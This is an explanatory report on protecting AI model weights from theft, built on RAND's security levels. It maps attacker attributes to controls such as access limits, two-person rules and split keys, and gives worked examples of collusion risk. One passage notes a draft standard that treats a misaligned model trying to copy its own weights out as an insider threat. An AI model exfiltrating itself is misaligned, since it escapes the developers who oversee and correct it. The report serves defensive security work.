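# Matching security controls to attacker attributes in the protection of AI model weights

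## Model weights, attacker attributes and security levels

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage and hold most of what the developer paid for. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Weight security is the practice of preventing that copying. It takes most of its methods from ordinary information security and some from counter-espionage, because the people who might want a leading company's weights range from amateur hackers to governments.

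Much of the literature builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, with Sella Nevo as lead author. RAND concentrated on weights, rather than code or training data, because a thief who has them needs little else. Building a comparable model from scratch takes data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which a thief may be able to work out from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out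 that a stolen training technique helps only a thief with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a weight file works at once.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy on someone else's machine. Many of the model's safeguards are in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give developers a reason to be careful.

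It is hard to say how often this has happened. RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak is not a theft. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the absence of publicly documented thefts is weak evidence that none have occurred.

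All of this concerns closed models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as some do, guarding particular copies no longer serves any purpose.

### Where the weights sit

A developer can't simply lock the weights in a vault, because the model works only while some computer has them loaded. RAND distinguishes five settings in which they need protection:

- **Training**, while the developer is still producing the weights.
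- **Research**, where staff experiment on large trained models, for instance by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose).
- **Internal deployment**, where the company's own staff and systems use the model.
- **Public service**, where customers send requests over the internet and receive the model's answers, and sometimes fine-tune a version of their own.
- **On a customer's premises**, where a separate organisation runs the model independently.

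The settings expose the weights to different people. A public service has to stay online, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines behind it, but its customers never need access to the weights. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the weights leave the developer's buildings, and the customer's administrators and government might also gain access to them. Inside the company, the difficulty is mostly the number of people with access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes this to the many teams needed to collect data and train a large model, and it considers the weights after the final stage of training the most likely immediate target. Security in practice can be looser than any of the five settings suggests. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though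 she expected companies to move towards keeping them only in data centres.

### Four attributes of an attacker

An attack vector is a way to get closer to the weights, such as a software flaw, a bribe or a tampered component. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to military takeover. A control is any technical, organisational or legal measure that blocks, slows or reveals an attack. The vectors an attacker can use depend on where the attacker's power comes from. Four sources of power, here called attributes, account for much of the variation.

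*Skill* is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, hardware and procedures. For example, a gifted hacker working alone might discover a flaw in the software that serves a model to customers, one unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day"). She might know nobody at the company, lose interest within a few weeks and have no government support.

*Insider access* is authorised access to the weights or the systems around them, whoever holds it and however they obtained it. The simplest case is an engineer whose job includes loading the weights and who decides to steal a copy, which he can do without knowing how to break into a system. The definition also covers a contractor, an employee who has taken a bribe, and an outsider who has obtained an employee's login, since they all use permissions that the company granted.

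*Patience* is the ability to work on an attack for months or years before it succeeds. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small, free program honestly and well for three years, until AI companies have built it into their systems. He then adds a few lines that send data elsewhere. Any competent programmer could write those lines, and he needs no account at an AI company, but the attack takes years of preparation.

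*Legal reach* is the power to compel a company, its host or its staff by law to hand over data or assist. For example, if an AI developer rents space in a data centre, a ministry in that country could order the centre's operator to surrender the disks within days, even if the ministry had no hackers and no contacts inside the developer.

Real attackers combine these attributes and can use one to gain another. A patient government, for example, can gain insider access by getting a loyal graduate hired at an AI company. So it makes sense to describe an attacker by a profile that lists how much of each attribute it has, with no overall score. The profile can also vary by target, since a large state may have legal reach over every company on its own soil and none over a company abroad.

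Money and willingness to be caught also matter, but the analysis below leaves them out. Money mostly buys the other attributes, for example by paying for a zero-day, a bribed employee or several years of salaries. Willingness to be caught affects which attacks are worth attempting, and RAND accounted for it in its feasibility estimates by asking whether an attacker would go ahead given the costs and the risk.

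### RAND's operational capacities

RAND sorts attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each defined to include the capacities of all lower categories. Each category's definition describes a reference team, and an operation belongs to the category if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" that team.

| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and prior access |
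|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1**: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the organisation |
| **OC2**: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| **OC3**: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information-security professionals; also insiders, with far fewer resources and less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have significant access to sensitive resources |
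| **OC4**: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| **OC5**: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in such fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources |

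The categories classify operations, so a single country can appear in more than one of them. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most. The budget covers only the specific operation, not the attacker's earlier spending. This matters most for states, whose extra cost for one more attack may be small because they already own the tools. The category titles are only examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict, so a hobbyist who could do the work of ten professionals would count as OC3. Such a case may become more plausible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay proposing a national security programme, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources.

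### The security levels

Each operational capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which RAND defines by the operations that a system should withstand:

- **SL1**: the system can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- **SL2**: it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target (OC2).
- **SL3**: it can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
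- **SL4**: it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
- **SL5**: one could "plausibly" claim that it thwarts most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5).

SL1 is defined only as likely to stop the attackers it covers, and the definition of SL5 is weaker still, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim it stops them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national-security community.

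RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures it estimates a system needs to reach that level. Each list includes everything on the lists below it. A level describes an outcome, and its benchmark is the experts' best guess at what produces that outcome. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that they should inform security teams' decisions without replacing them. The 2026 follow-up keeps the definitions of the capacities and levels unchanged, but renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of levels for algorithmic know-how. This report uses the older names.

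### How RAND made the framework

The framework rests mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people (its concluding chapter says 31): six information-security specialists from national-security bodies in government, six prominent security experts from industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The group is strong on skill but thin on insider access, with two specialists. RAND lists no category of legal experts, although some of the government interviewees may well have known the relevant law.

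RAND first drew up the five capacities in consultation with experts, then compiled the attack vectors from the literature and interviews. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had no public evidence.

Next, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score represented the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace defences, roughly SL1. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, collected their objections, and then held workshops where they debated the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average, and it discarded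 any claim of infeasibility that a documented attack had disproved. Finally, RAND built the benchmarks by using the scores to decide the level at which each measure should first appear, then revised the lists over several rounds with the experts.

The experts broadly agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do and on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5, with opinions ranging from the view that the SL3 benchmark would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One of these views is badly wrong, and public evidence can't easily show which, so the higher levels are best read as an informed compromise. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

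### One scale or four attributes

RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation, but writes that "we simplify these factors into a single scale." It does so because companies and policymakers want to say that a more dangerous model needs more protection, which requires some ordering of threats from lesser to greater. RAND advises readers to find the category that best fits the operation they fear, and to adapt their defences where the fit is poor.

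Expertise corresponds to skill in RAND's list of factors, and existing access corresponds to insider access. Patience is not on the list, but the definitions include time, which grows from days to years as headcount and budget grow. A volunteer using free software doesn't fit this pattern, because he has the time of an OC5 operation but the staff and money of OC1 or OC2. Legal reach fits even less well. OC4 and OC5 resources include "legal cover", but this presumably means protecting attackers from the law, not using the law against the company, so a ministry with a signed order has no clear place on the scale. RAND notes that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign country stealing weights in secret. It warns that organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home will find their weights much harder to secure than the report implies.

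RAND also states that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. Better protection against malicious code, for example, does not stop someone who walks into the building or recruits an employee. If that is right, a defender has to know which attacker attributes each control addresses and which it leaves untouched. A separate question is whether a single level, such as SL3 or SL5, can certify coverage of all four attributes, meaning that there is evidence the system resists every attacker in a named class.

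## How a control answers an attacker attribute

Splitting an attack into steps and asking what the attacker needs for each one helps show which attributes a control addresses. An engineer who steals the weights uses her permission to open the file, then needs a way to get terabytes of data out of the company. The volunteer with the free program uses patience to get his code into an AI company's systems, and a little skill to write the lines that send data elsewhere. A ministry with a court order may need only one step.

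An attribute makes an attack vector feasible when it lets the attacker complete a step they otherwise could not. A control answers the attribute on that vector if it blocks that step, but it may do nothing on another vector. For example, requiring a physical security key as well as a password at login stops a hacker who has guessed an engineer's password, so it answers skill on that vector. It does not stop a hacker who exploits a flaw in the server and never has to log in.

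Controls also differ in how thoroughly they block a step of an attack. Some make an attribute useless. For example, if a company revokes an employee's permission to read the weights, he has no insider access left to abuse. Others raise how much of an attribute the attacker needs. Disconnecting a network from the outside world makes hacking into it much harder, but RAND still gave a top-priority state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting digital access to such a network.

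Some controls only reveal that an attacker is using an attribute. A log of who opened the weight file doesn't stop anyone from opening it, but it helps if the thief fears being caught or if somebody reads the log before the copy is complete. A company can make a timely reading more likely by building in a delay, and RAND's SL4 benchmark includes enforced "time-buffered review". These controls help least against an attacker's legal reach, because a developer that receives a court order already knows about it. They could still help if the order goes to the developer's data-centre operator, which might have to keep it secret.

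### Scoring the attack vectors

RAND links attackers to controls through 38 attack vectors, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover digital attacks: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks, non-trivial access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

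Each feasibility score in RAND's table represents a range of probabilities that an attack will succeed. A score of 1 means up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if the attacker also needs several other attacks to obtain them.

A measure against a vector is introduced at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. The table below applies this rule to eight vectors. The scores are RAND's, and the last column is a judgement based on the definition above.

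| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at | Attribute behind the hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 | Skill, in small amounts |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 | Skill |
| Tampering with outside code the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 | Skill or patience |
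| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 | Insider access |
| Access that the organisation approves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 | Insider access |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 | Patience |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 | Skill |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 | None of the four |

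RAND's lists broadly follow the rule. Insider-threat programmes first appear at SL3, where bribery becomes feasible, and protection against the simplest attacks on emissions first appears at SL4. The match is not always exact, partly because RAND also allowed for the need for layered defence.

The rule matters most for vectors that score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for more capable attackers, because it gives a company aiming for SL3 no reason to defend against them. Examples include candidate placement, side-channel attacks and armed break-ins. RAND counts eight such vectors in its text, but nine rows of its table fit the description.

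Each score describes the actor in the category who is most capable of that attack. In OC3, which contains both criminal syndicates and insiders, the 4 for zero-days presumably describes a syndicate, while the 5 for expanding illegitimate access could describe either. A note under the table refers instead to "a single arbitrary actor", but the definitions that RAND gave its experts refer to the most capable one. Scoring the most capable actor is a cautious choice for a defender, and at SL3 RAND accordingly includes every measure needed against any member of the group. But because the scores in a column may describe different actors, no real attacker need match all of them, and the column can't show how much skill or access a given attack requires.

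The scores can fail to reflect an attacker's patience, as candidate placement shows. Suppose two friends who share a cause agree that one of them will train as a researcher, get a job at an AI company and wait. The plan needs little besides time, so their staff and budget put them in OC1 or OC2, where the vector scores 1. Under the rule, defences aimed at the hiring step can wait until SL4. The SL3 controls on insiders would still apply once the friend has the job, because he then needs the same permissions as any dishonest employee.

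A score of 1 can also leave a real risk because, as RAND notes, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If ten groups independently try an attack that has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent, but the rule would still treat the attack as infeasible.

The scores are firmer for some attributes than for others. Experts largely agreed on the four digital categories, which depend mainly on skill. Their opinions varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and non-trivial access to data, which include most of the vectors that depend on patience or on recruiting insiders. Legal reach has no score of its own because none of the 38 vectors is simply a legal order. Organisational leverage attacks and organisationally approved access seem closest.

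The scores also describe feasibility in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. It rates each attribute from 0 to 3:

- Skill runs from none (0) through an ordinary programmer (1) and a professional hacker (2) to someone who can regularly find zero-days (3).
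- Insider access runs from none (0) through an ordinary account at the company (1) and permission to copy the weights (2) to control of two people who have that permission (3).
- Patience runs from days (0) through months (1) and about a year (2) to several years (3).
- Legal reach runs from none (0) through the ability to ask a foreign court for help (1) and the power to compel the company's data-centre operator (2) to the power to compel the developer itself (3).

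Each of the four routes to the weights has a minimum rating for each of the four attributes. An attacker who meets all four of a route's minimums can use that route.

| | Skill | Insider access | Patience | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routes (minimum needed)** | | | | |
| Software exploit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying by an employee | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Implant in a component | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
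| Court order to the data-centre operator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Attackers (what they have)** | | | | |
| Criminal group | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Employee | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| State service | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The criminal group can use only the software exploit, and the employee can only copy the file. The state service can use the exploit, the implant and the court order, but it can't copy the file directly because its one account at the company lacks permission. Adding up the ratings would give the criminal group and the employee the same score of 3, but they have no route in common, so a defender who knew only the totals couldn't tell which route to close.

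Now suppose the company introduces dual authorisation, so that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval. This raises the insider access needed to copy them from 2 to 3.

| Route | Criminal group | Employee | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploit | Open | Closed | Open |
| Copying by an employee | Closed | **Open before, closed after** | Closed |
| Implant in a component | Closed | Closed | Open |
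| Court order to the data-centre operator | Closed | Closed | Open |

Dual authorisation closes one of the five open combinations. It stops the employee completely but does not affect the other attackers' open routes. The criminals' exploit gives them control of a server that already has the weights loaded, so they never need approval. The implant also works inside the system and bypasses approval in the same way, and the data-centre operator hands over disks without using the developer's approval process.

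Encrypting the stored weights would change a different row. If the developer kept the keys itself, a court order to the data-centre operator would produce only unreadable disks. The state would then need legal reach of 3, enough to compel the developer to hand over the keys. This would block the court-order route for the state service but would not affect the employee. Encryption would protect only stored copies, since a machine running the model ordinarily has the decrypted weights in memory.

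Attackers can also change their ratings. If the criminal group bribes an engineer who has permission to copy the weights, its insider access rises from 0 to 2. Without dual authorisation, this would open the copying route to the criminals as well, so the control stops an attack that wasn't apparent from their original profile. The state service could spend several years getting two recruits hired. Its insider access would then reach 3, and the copying route would open despite dual authorisation. Against this attacker, the control raises the number of recruits needed from one to two.

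The model leaves out a good deal. Its fixed minimums imply that skill cannot make up for a lack of patience, although a very good hacker can often finish sooner. The result also depends on how each route works. If the criminals instead took over an engineer's laptop and used her login to request a copy, dual authorisation would hinder them because they would also need the second approval.

### Controls set against attributes

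The table below applies the same reasoning to ten measures from the benchmarks. The level given for each measure is the first at which it, or its nearest equivalent, appears on RAND's lists. RAND did not rate measures by attribute, so the entries are judgements about typical attacks. "Removes", "raises" and "reveals" mean what they did earlier, and "partial" means that a control works on only some of the routes an attribute opens.

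| Control | Skill | Insider access | Patience | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular software updates (SL1) | Raises | None | None | None |
| Physical security keys at login (SL2) | Raises | Partial: stops many stolen logins, but not their owners | None | None |
| Review of suppliers (SL2) | Partial: may find careless suppliers | None | Raises | None |
| Fewer people with access (SL3) | Partial: fewer logins to steal | Removes, for those excluded | Partial: fewer jobs worth infiltrating | None |
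| Dual authorisation (SL3) | Partial: a thief needs two logins | Raises | Partial: a recruiter needs two recruits | None |
| Insider-threat programme (SL3) | None | Reveals | Partial: may expose a recruit | None |
| Automated detection of unusual activity (SL3) | Reveals | Reveals | Partial: a slow thief may look normal | Partial: may expose a secret order to a host |
| Confidential computing (SL4) | Partial: protects data in memory | Partial: shuts out the host's administrators | None | Partial: the host can't read what it holds |
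| Hardware limits on outgoing data (SL4) | Raises | Raises | Partial: a slow leak may stay under the limit | Partial: the developer may have to lift the limit |
| Completely isolated network for stored weights (SL5) | Raises | Partial: people inside still have access | Partial: an implant may arrive with new equipment | None |

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it, so the owner of the machine can't simply read it. It is one of only three controls in the table that help against legal reach, and none of the three is a full defense. Most of the other controls separate people who have permission from people who don't, and a valid order to the developer in effect gives the state permission. Keeping no copy of the weights in any country whose orders the company fears would address legal reach more directly, but the company would still be subject to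 orders from its home country.

A control can also answer one attribute while giving the attacker more opportunities to use another. The SL1 benchmark from RAND recommends cloud providers' data centres for physical security. This is sensible for a small company, since a large provider has better locks and guards. But moving the weights there also adds an organisation that a government can compel and whose staff a criminal could bribe. A table that listed only benefits would omit this, so a company should also ask what new risks each control creates.

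### Why attributes and controls don't pair off

Some controls address more than one attacker attribute. RAND says that measures against insiders at SL3 also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders or take over employees' devices. Specialist teams therefore can't treat each attribute separately, with one team handling software updates against hackers and another handling background checks on employees.

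A hacker who takes over an engineer's laptop has used skill to gain insider access, and the company's systems then treat him as the engineer. Dual authorisation and restricted interfaces hinder him as they would hinder the engineer, because they answer insider access regardless of who holds it. The same controls therefore work against several kinds of attacker. They do not address the skill he used to get into the laptop, or attacks that never use an employee's permissions.

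The same reasoning extends to AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against top-priority state attacks, treats a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. It predicts that defences against such models will overlap substantially with those against states, though the current revision includes no measures specific to such models. The overlap is plausible for steps such as getting data out of the building, but less obvious for others, because background checks have no clear equivalent for a model and a model may have permissions that no single employee has.

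A table of this kind is open to a reasonable objection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to match individual controls to types of algorithmic insight, because a single insight often exists as code, documents and human memory at the same time, and a thief could take it in whichever form is least protected. They consider such a mapping incomplete and potentially misleading, so they define a full set of measures for each level instead.

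Attackers raise a similar difficulty because they can have several attributes at once and use one to gain another. A company that read only the patience column, for example, could overlook a patient attacker who has used the time to gain insider access. The objection has less force here because a weight file is a single kind of object and the table lists partial answers as well as full ones. It is still a good reason to use the table to look for gaps and not to choose controls from one column alone.

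### Whether strength in one area makes up for a gap in another

RAND argues that investing against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, because different attack vectors can often provide independent paths to the weights. If a company secured its main servers thoroughly but left a less protected copy elsewhere, a thief would take that copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise conclude that no single measure can give complete protection.

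Suppose a thief can try two independent routes, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. If the company spends heavily on defending the first route and cuts its chance to 5 per cent, the total falls to 52.5 per cent. Almost all the remaining risk now comes from the second route, so no further spending on the first can bring the total below 50 per cent.

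Within a single route, a strong control makes up for a weak one. If a thief has to get through two independent layers of defence and has a 20 per cent chance at each, his chance of getting through both is 4 per cent. This is why the benchmarks require two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Whether layers are independent depends on the attacker. Eight layers may be a serious obstacle for a hacker who has to find a different flaw in each one. But they amount to one layer against an administrator who can switch off all eight, or a government that can order the company to open them. The company therefore learns little from the number of layers about its protection against insider access or legal reach unless it also knows who controls each layer.

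RAND's claim is about categories of attack vector, which don't correspond one-to-one with attacker attributes. The human-intelligence category alone includes bribery, which gains insider access, and candidate placement, which mostly takes patience. RAND also points out that insider threats span many categories. The claim still applies to attributes when an attacker who is strong in only one of them has a complete route to the weights. The employee in the worked example has such a route, as does a ministry that can compel the data-centre operator. Better defences against software exploits would not affect either of them.

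The claim fails where different routes have to pass through the same point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attacks usually combine several vectors, and RAND counts a vector as successful even if it achieves only one step of the attack. Many of the 38 vectors are therefore not complete paths, and some of them probably converge at a later step. Hackers, dishonest employees and tampered components may all have to send terabytes over the same outgoing connection, so a strict limit there could make up for weaknesses in several categories at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, proposes a scheme meant to extend the time needed for covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

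A limit on the outgoing connection only protects against weights being taken through that connection. It doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building or a data-centre operator from handing one to the police, and it doesn't cover a forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop. RAND therefore asks companies to gather all copies onto a small number of monitored systems at SL2, and describes this as a prerequisite for many other forms of control.

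## Fewer people with access and two-person rules against insiders

Once a company has gathered its copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, it still has to decide who may use the weights. Access minimisation reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and limits what each can do. Two-person integrity forbids anyone to perform a sensitive act or enter a sensitive place alone. Dual authorisation applies this rule to commands and approvals. Vetting reduces the chance that someone with access is dishonest, and monitoring helps detect misuse.

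### Using the weights without reading them

Most people who work on a model need to run or train it, but few need to see its weights. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, even authorised staff therefore cannot read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. They work through a software interface instead, and RAND suggests three ways to build one.

The most restrictive design offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, a user sends in text and gets back the model's answer. For further training, a researcher sends in inputs as lists of numbers and gets back the output of the model's final layer. She then sends corrections to that output and gets back the matching corrections to the inputs, while the weights stay on the server. Reviewing these functions is difficult because unsafe ones can look harmless. If a function returns a single weight,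 a program could call it repeatedly until it had them all. A function that scores the model's outputs by any formula the researcher supplies is also unsafe, because an engineer can write a formula whose score reveals the weights.

Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a 1 TB model. But a compressed copy or part of a model can still work well, so RAND advises companies to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. A tenfold reduction cuts the time to a little over eight years.

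Together, fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 GB a year. RAND's example of a total limit is under 1 per cent of the model's size, or 10 GB. To stay within that limit, the company would have to cut each quota to about 17 MB a month or grant fewer quotas.

The least restrictive design puts the weights on an isolated network in a secure room, where engineers may run anything and read everything. This works only if nobody carries an electronic device in or out. People can still leave with whatever they remember or write down, but that is a tiny fraction of the weights.

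RAND's designs cap the number of people with each kind of access at 100 for the output-limited server, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and no outside company's service gets access. The restrictions mainly hinder research. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, satisfy none of the three designs because they give the user the full weights.

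### Approval by a second person

Some staff still have to copy the weights, for example to set up a new data centre. Under dual authorisation, an engineer files a request, and the system holds it until a second authorised person, logged in separately, reviews and approves it. The system then makes the copy and records both names. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people to approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

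The same benchmark requires at least two people to approve any change to security-relevant code. This matters as much as the rule on copying, because an engineer who could change the interface alone could add a function that returns the weights and never have to request a copy.

The two-person rule works only if no one can bypass it. RAND lists three ways to do so: a "force" option that skips the approval, direct access to the underlying files, and a bug in the approval software. The software counts logins, so an attacker who takes over two employees' laptops could also use one to approve the other's request overnight. At SL4, RAND counters this by requiring at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the interface code and its approval, so that other staff have time to see the change and block it.

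### Split keys and two people in the room

Anyone who compromises the software that enforces an approval rule can bypass the rule. Splitting an encryption key gives a stronger guarantee, because the stored weights stay unreadable until two people have each supplied their part. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* accepts either method for operations on the weights.

A company can split a key between two people so that neither learns anything about it alone. Suppose the key is a four-digit number, 7294. The company picks a random number, say 3658, and gives it to Alice. It gives Bob the difference, 3636. Together they can add the two numbers to recover the key. (If the difference is negative, the company adds 10,000, and the holders drop any fifth digit when they add.) Each number alone leaves every possible key as likely as before, whereas cutting the key in half would give each holder half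 of it. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same.

If either Alice or Bob loses a number, the key is gone. A company can avoid this by giving parts to more people and letting any two of them recover the key. One method is to draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and give each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with any key. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exactly true.) However, each extra holder creates more pairs who could collude, from three pairs with three holders to 190 with 20.

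A recovery service for lost keys would undo the protection, since a thief could apply to it too. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore allows no backup route, so data is lost if its key is lost. The parts of the key also have to be combined whenever someone uses it, and this has to happen inside a device that neither holder controls.

Two-person rules can also apply to rooms. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets only people with its highest clearance enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers and staff one clearance level below, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do. The entrances have two interlocking doors to stop anyone from following a colleague in.

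RAND requires everyone's access to be supervised at SL5. Its SL4 benchmark already requires guards and digital systems to stop any one person or pair of people from gaining access without further approval. This is stricter than two-person integrity because it assumes that the two people might be working together. The second person also has to understand what the first is doing, because a guard who can't read the commands on a screen can stop someone from removing a disk but not from running the wrong program.

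### The arithmetic of collusion

How much a second person helps depends on how many people could be that second person. Suppose that each person with access is corrupt, meaning willing to help steal the weights, with a probability of 1 per cent, and that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. In a group of *n* people:

- The chance of at least one corrupt person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.
- The chance of at least two is 1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. The last term is the chance of exactly one.

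| People with access | At least one corrupt | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

A two-person rule is worthwhile only when few people have access. If each authorised person independently has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, a company with 20 of them has an 18 per cent chance of having at least one corrupt person, which is enough for a theft if one person can act alone. If a theft takes two people, the chance of having enough corrupt people falls to 1.7 per cent. With 500 authorised people, the same rule cuts the chance only from 99 to 96 per cent, which is hardly worth the trouble, and requiring a third approver barely helps.

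Shrinking a small group also lowers the chance of a corrupt pair more than proportionally. Halving the group from 20 to 10 cuts that chance to about 0.4 per cent, a quarter of what it was. Halving each person's chance of being corrupt has almost the same effect, so better vetting and fewer people can substitute for each other.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that 1 per cent of people are corrupt. If only one person in 1,000 were corrupt, a group of 500 would have a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one corrupt person and a 9 per cent chance of containing at least two.

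### Collusion in practice

Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. Colleagues share grievances, friends and managers, and a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights may approach many of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a service targets the group. If it does, each person has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, and if it doesn't, everyone is honest. Each person's overall chance of being corrupt is still 1 per cent. In a group of 20, the chance of at least one corrupt person falls to about 9 per cent, but the chance of at least two rises to about 6 per cent. The two-person rule is then more than three times as likely to fail, which a check of the average alone would miss.

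Corruption can also spread from one person to another. If a lone corrupt employee has a one-in-five chance of persuading an honest colleague to help, the chance of a working pair among 20 people rises from 1.7 to 5 per cent. Persuasion may be easy, because, as RAND points out, recruiters can lie about who they are and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. They might tell an employee who wants AI progress to slow down that the theft will help to slow it. Two people could therefore work for the same intelligence service while believing they served different causes. Recruiters can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one harmless file, and then threaten to report the employee unless she does more.

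However, two corrupt employees may never find each other. If one sounds out a colleague at random, the chance that the colleague is also corrupt is 1 per cent whatever the size of the group, and an honest colleague might report the conversation. If every corrupt employee tries this once, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most about 0.2 per cent in a group of 20 and 5 per cent in a group of 500. The table therefore overstates the risk from disgruntled individuals. It is more accurate for an outside organiser, who already knows both recruits and can introduce them.

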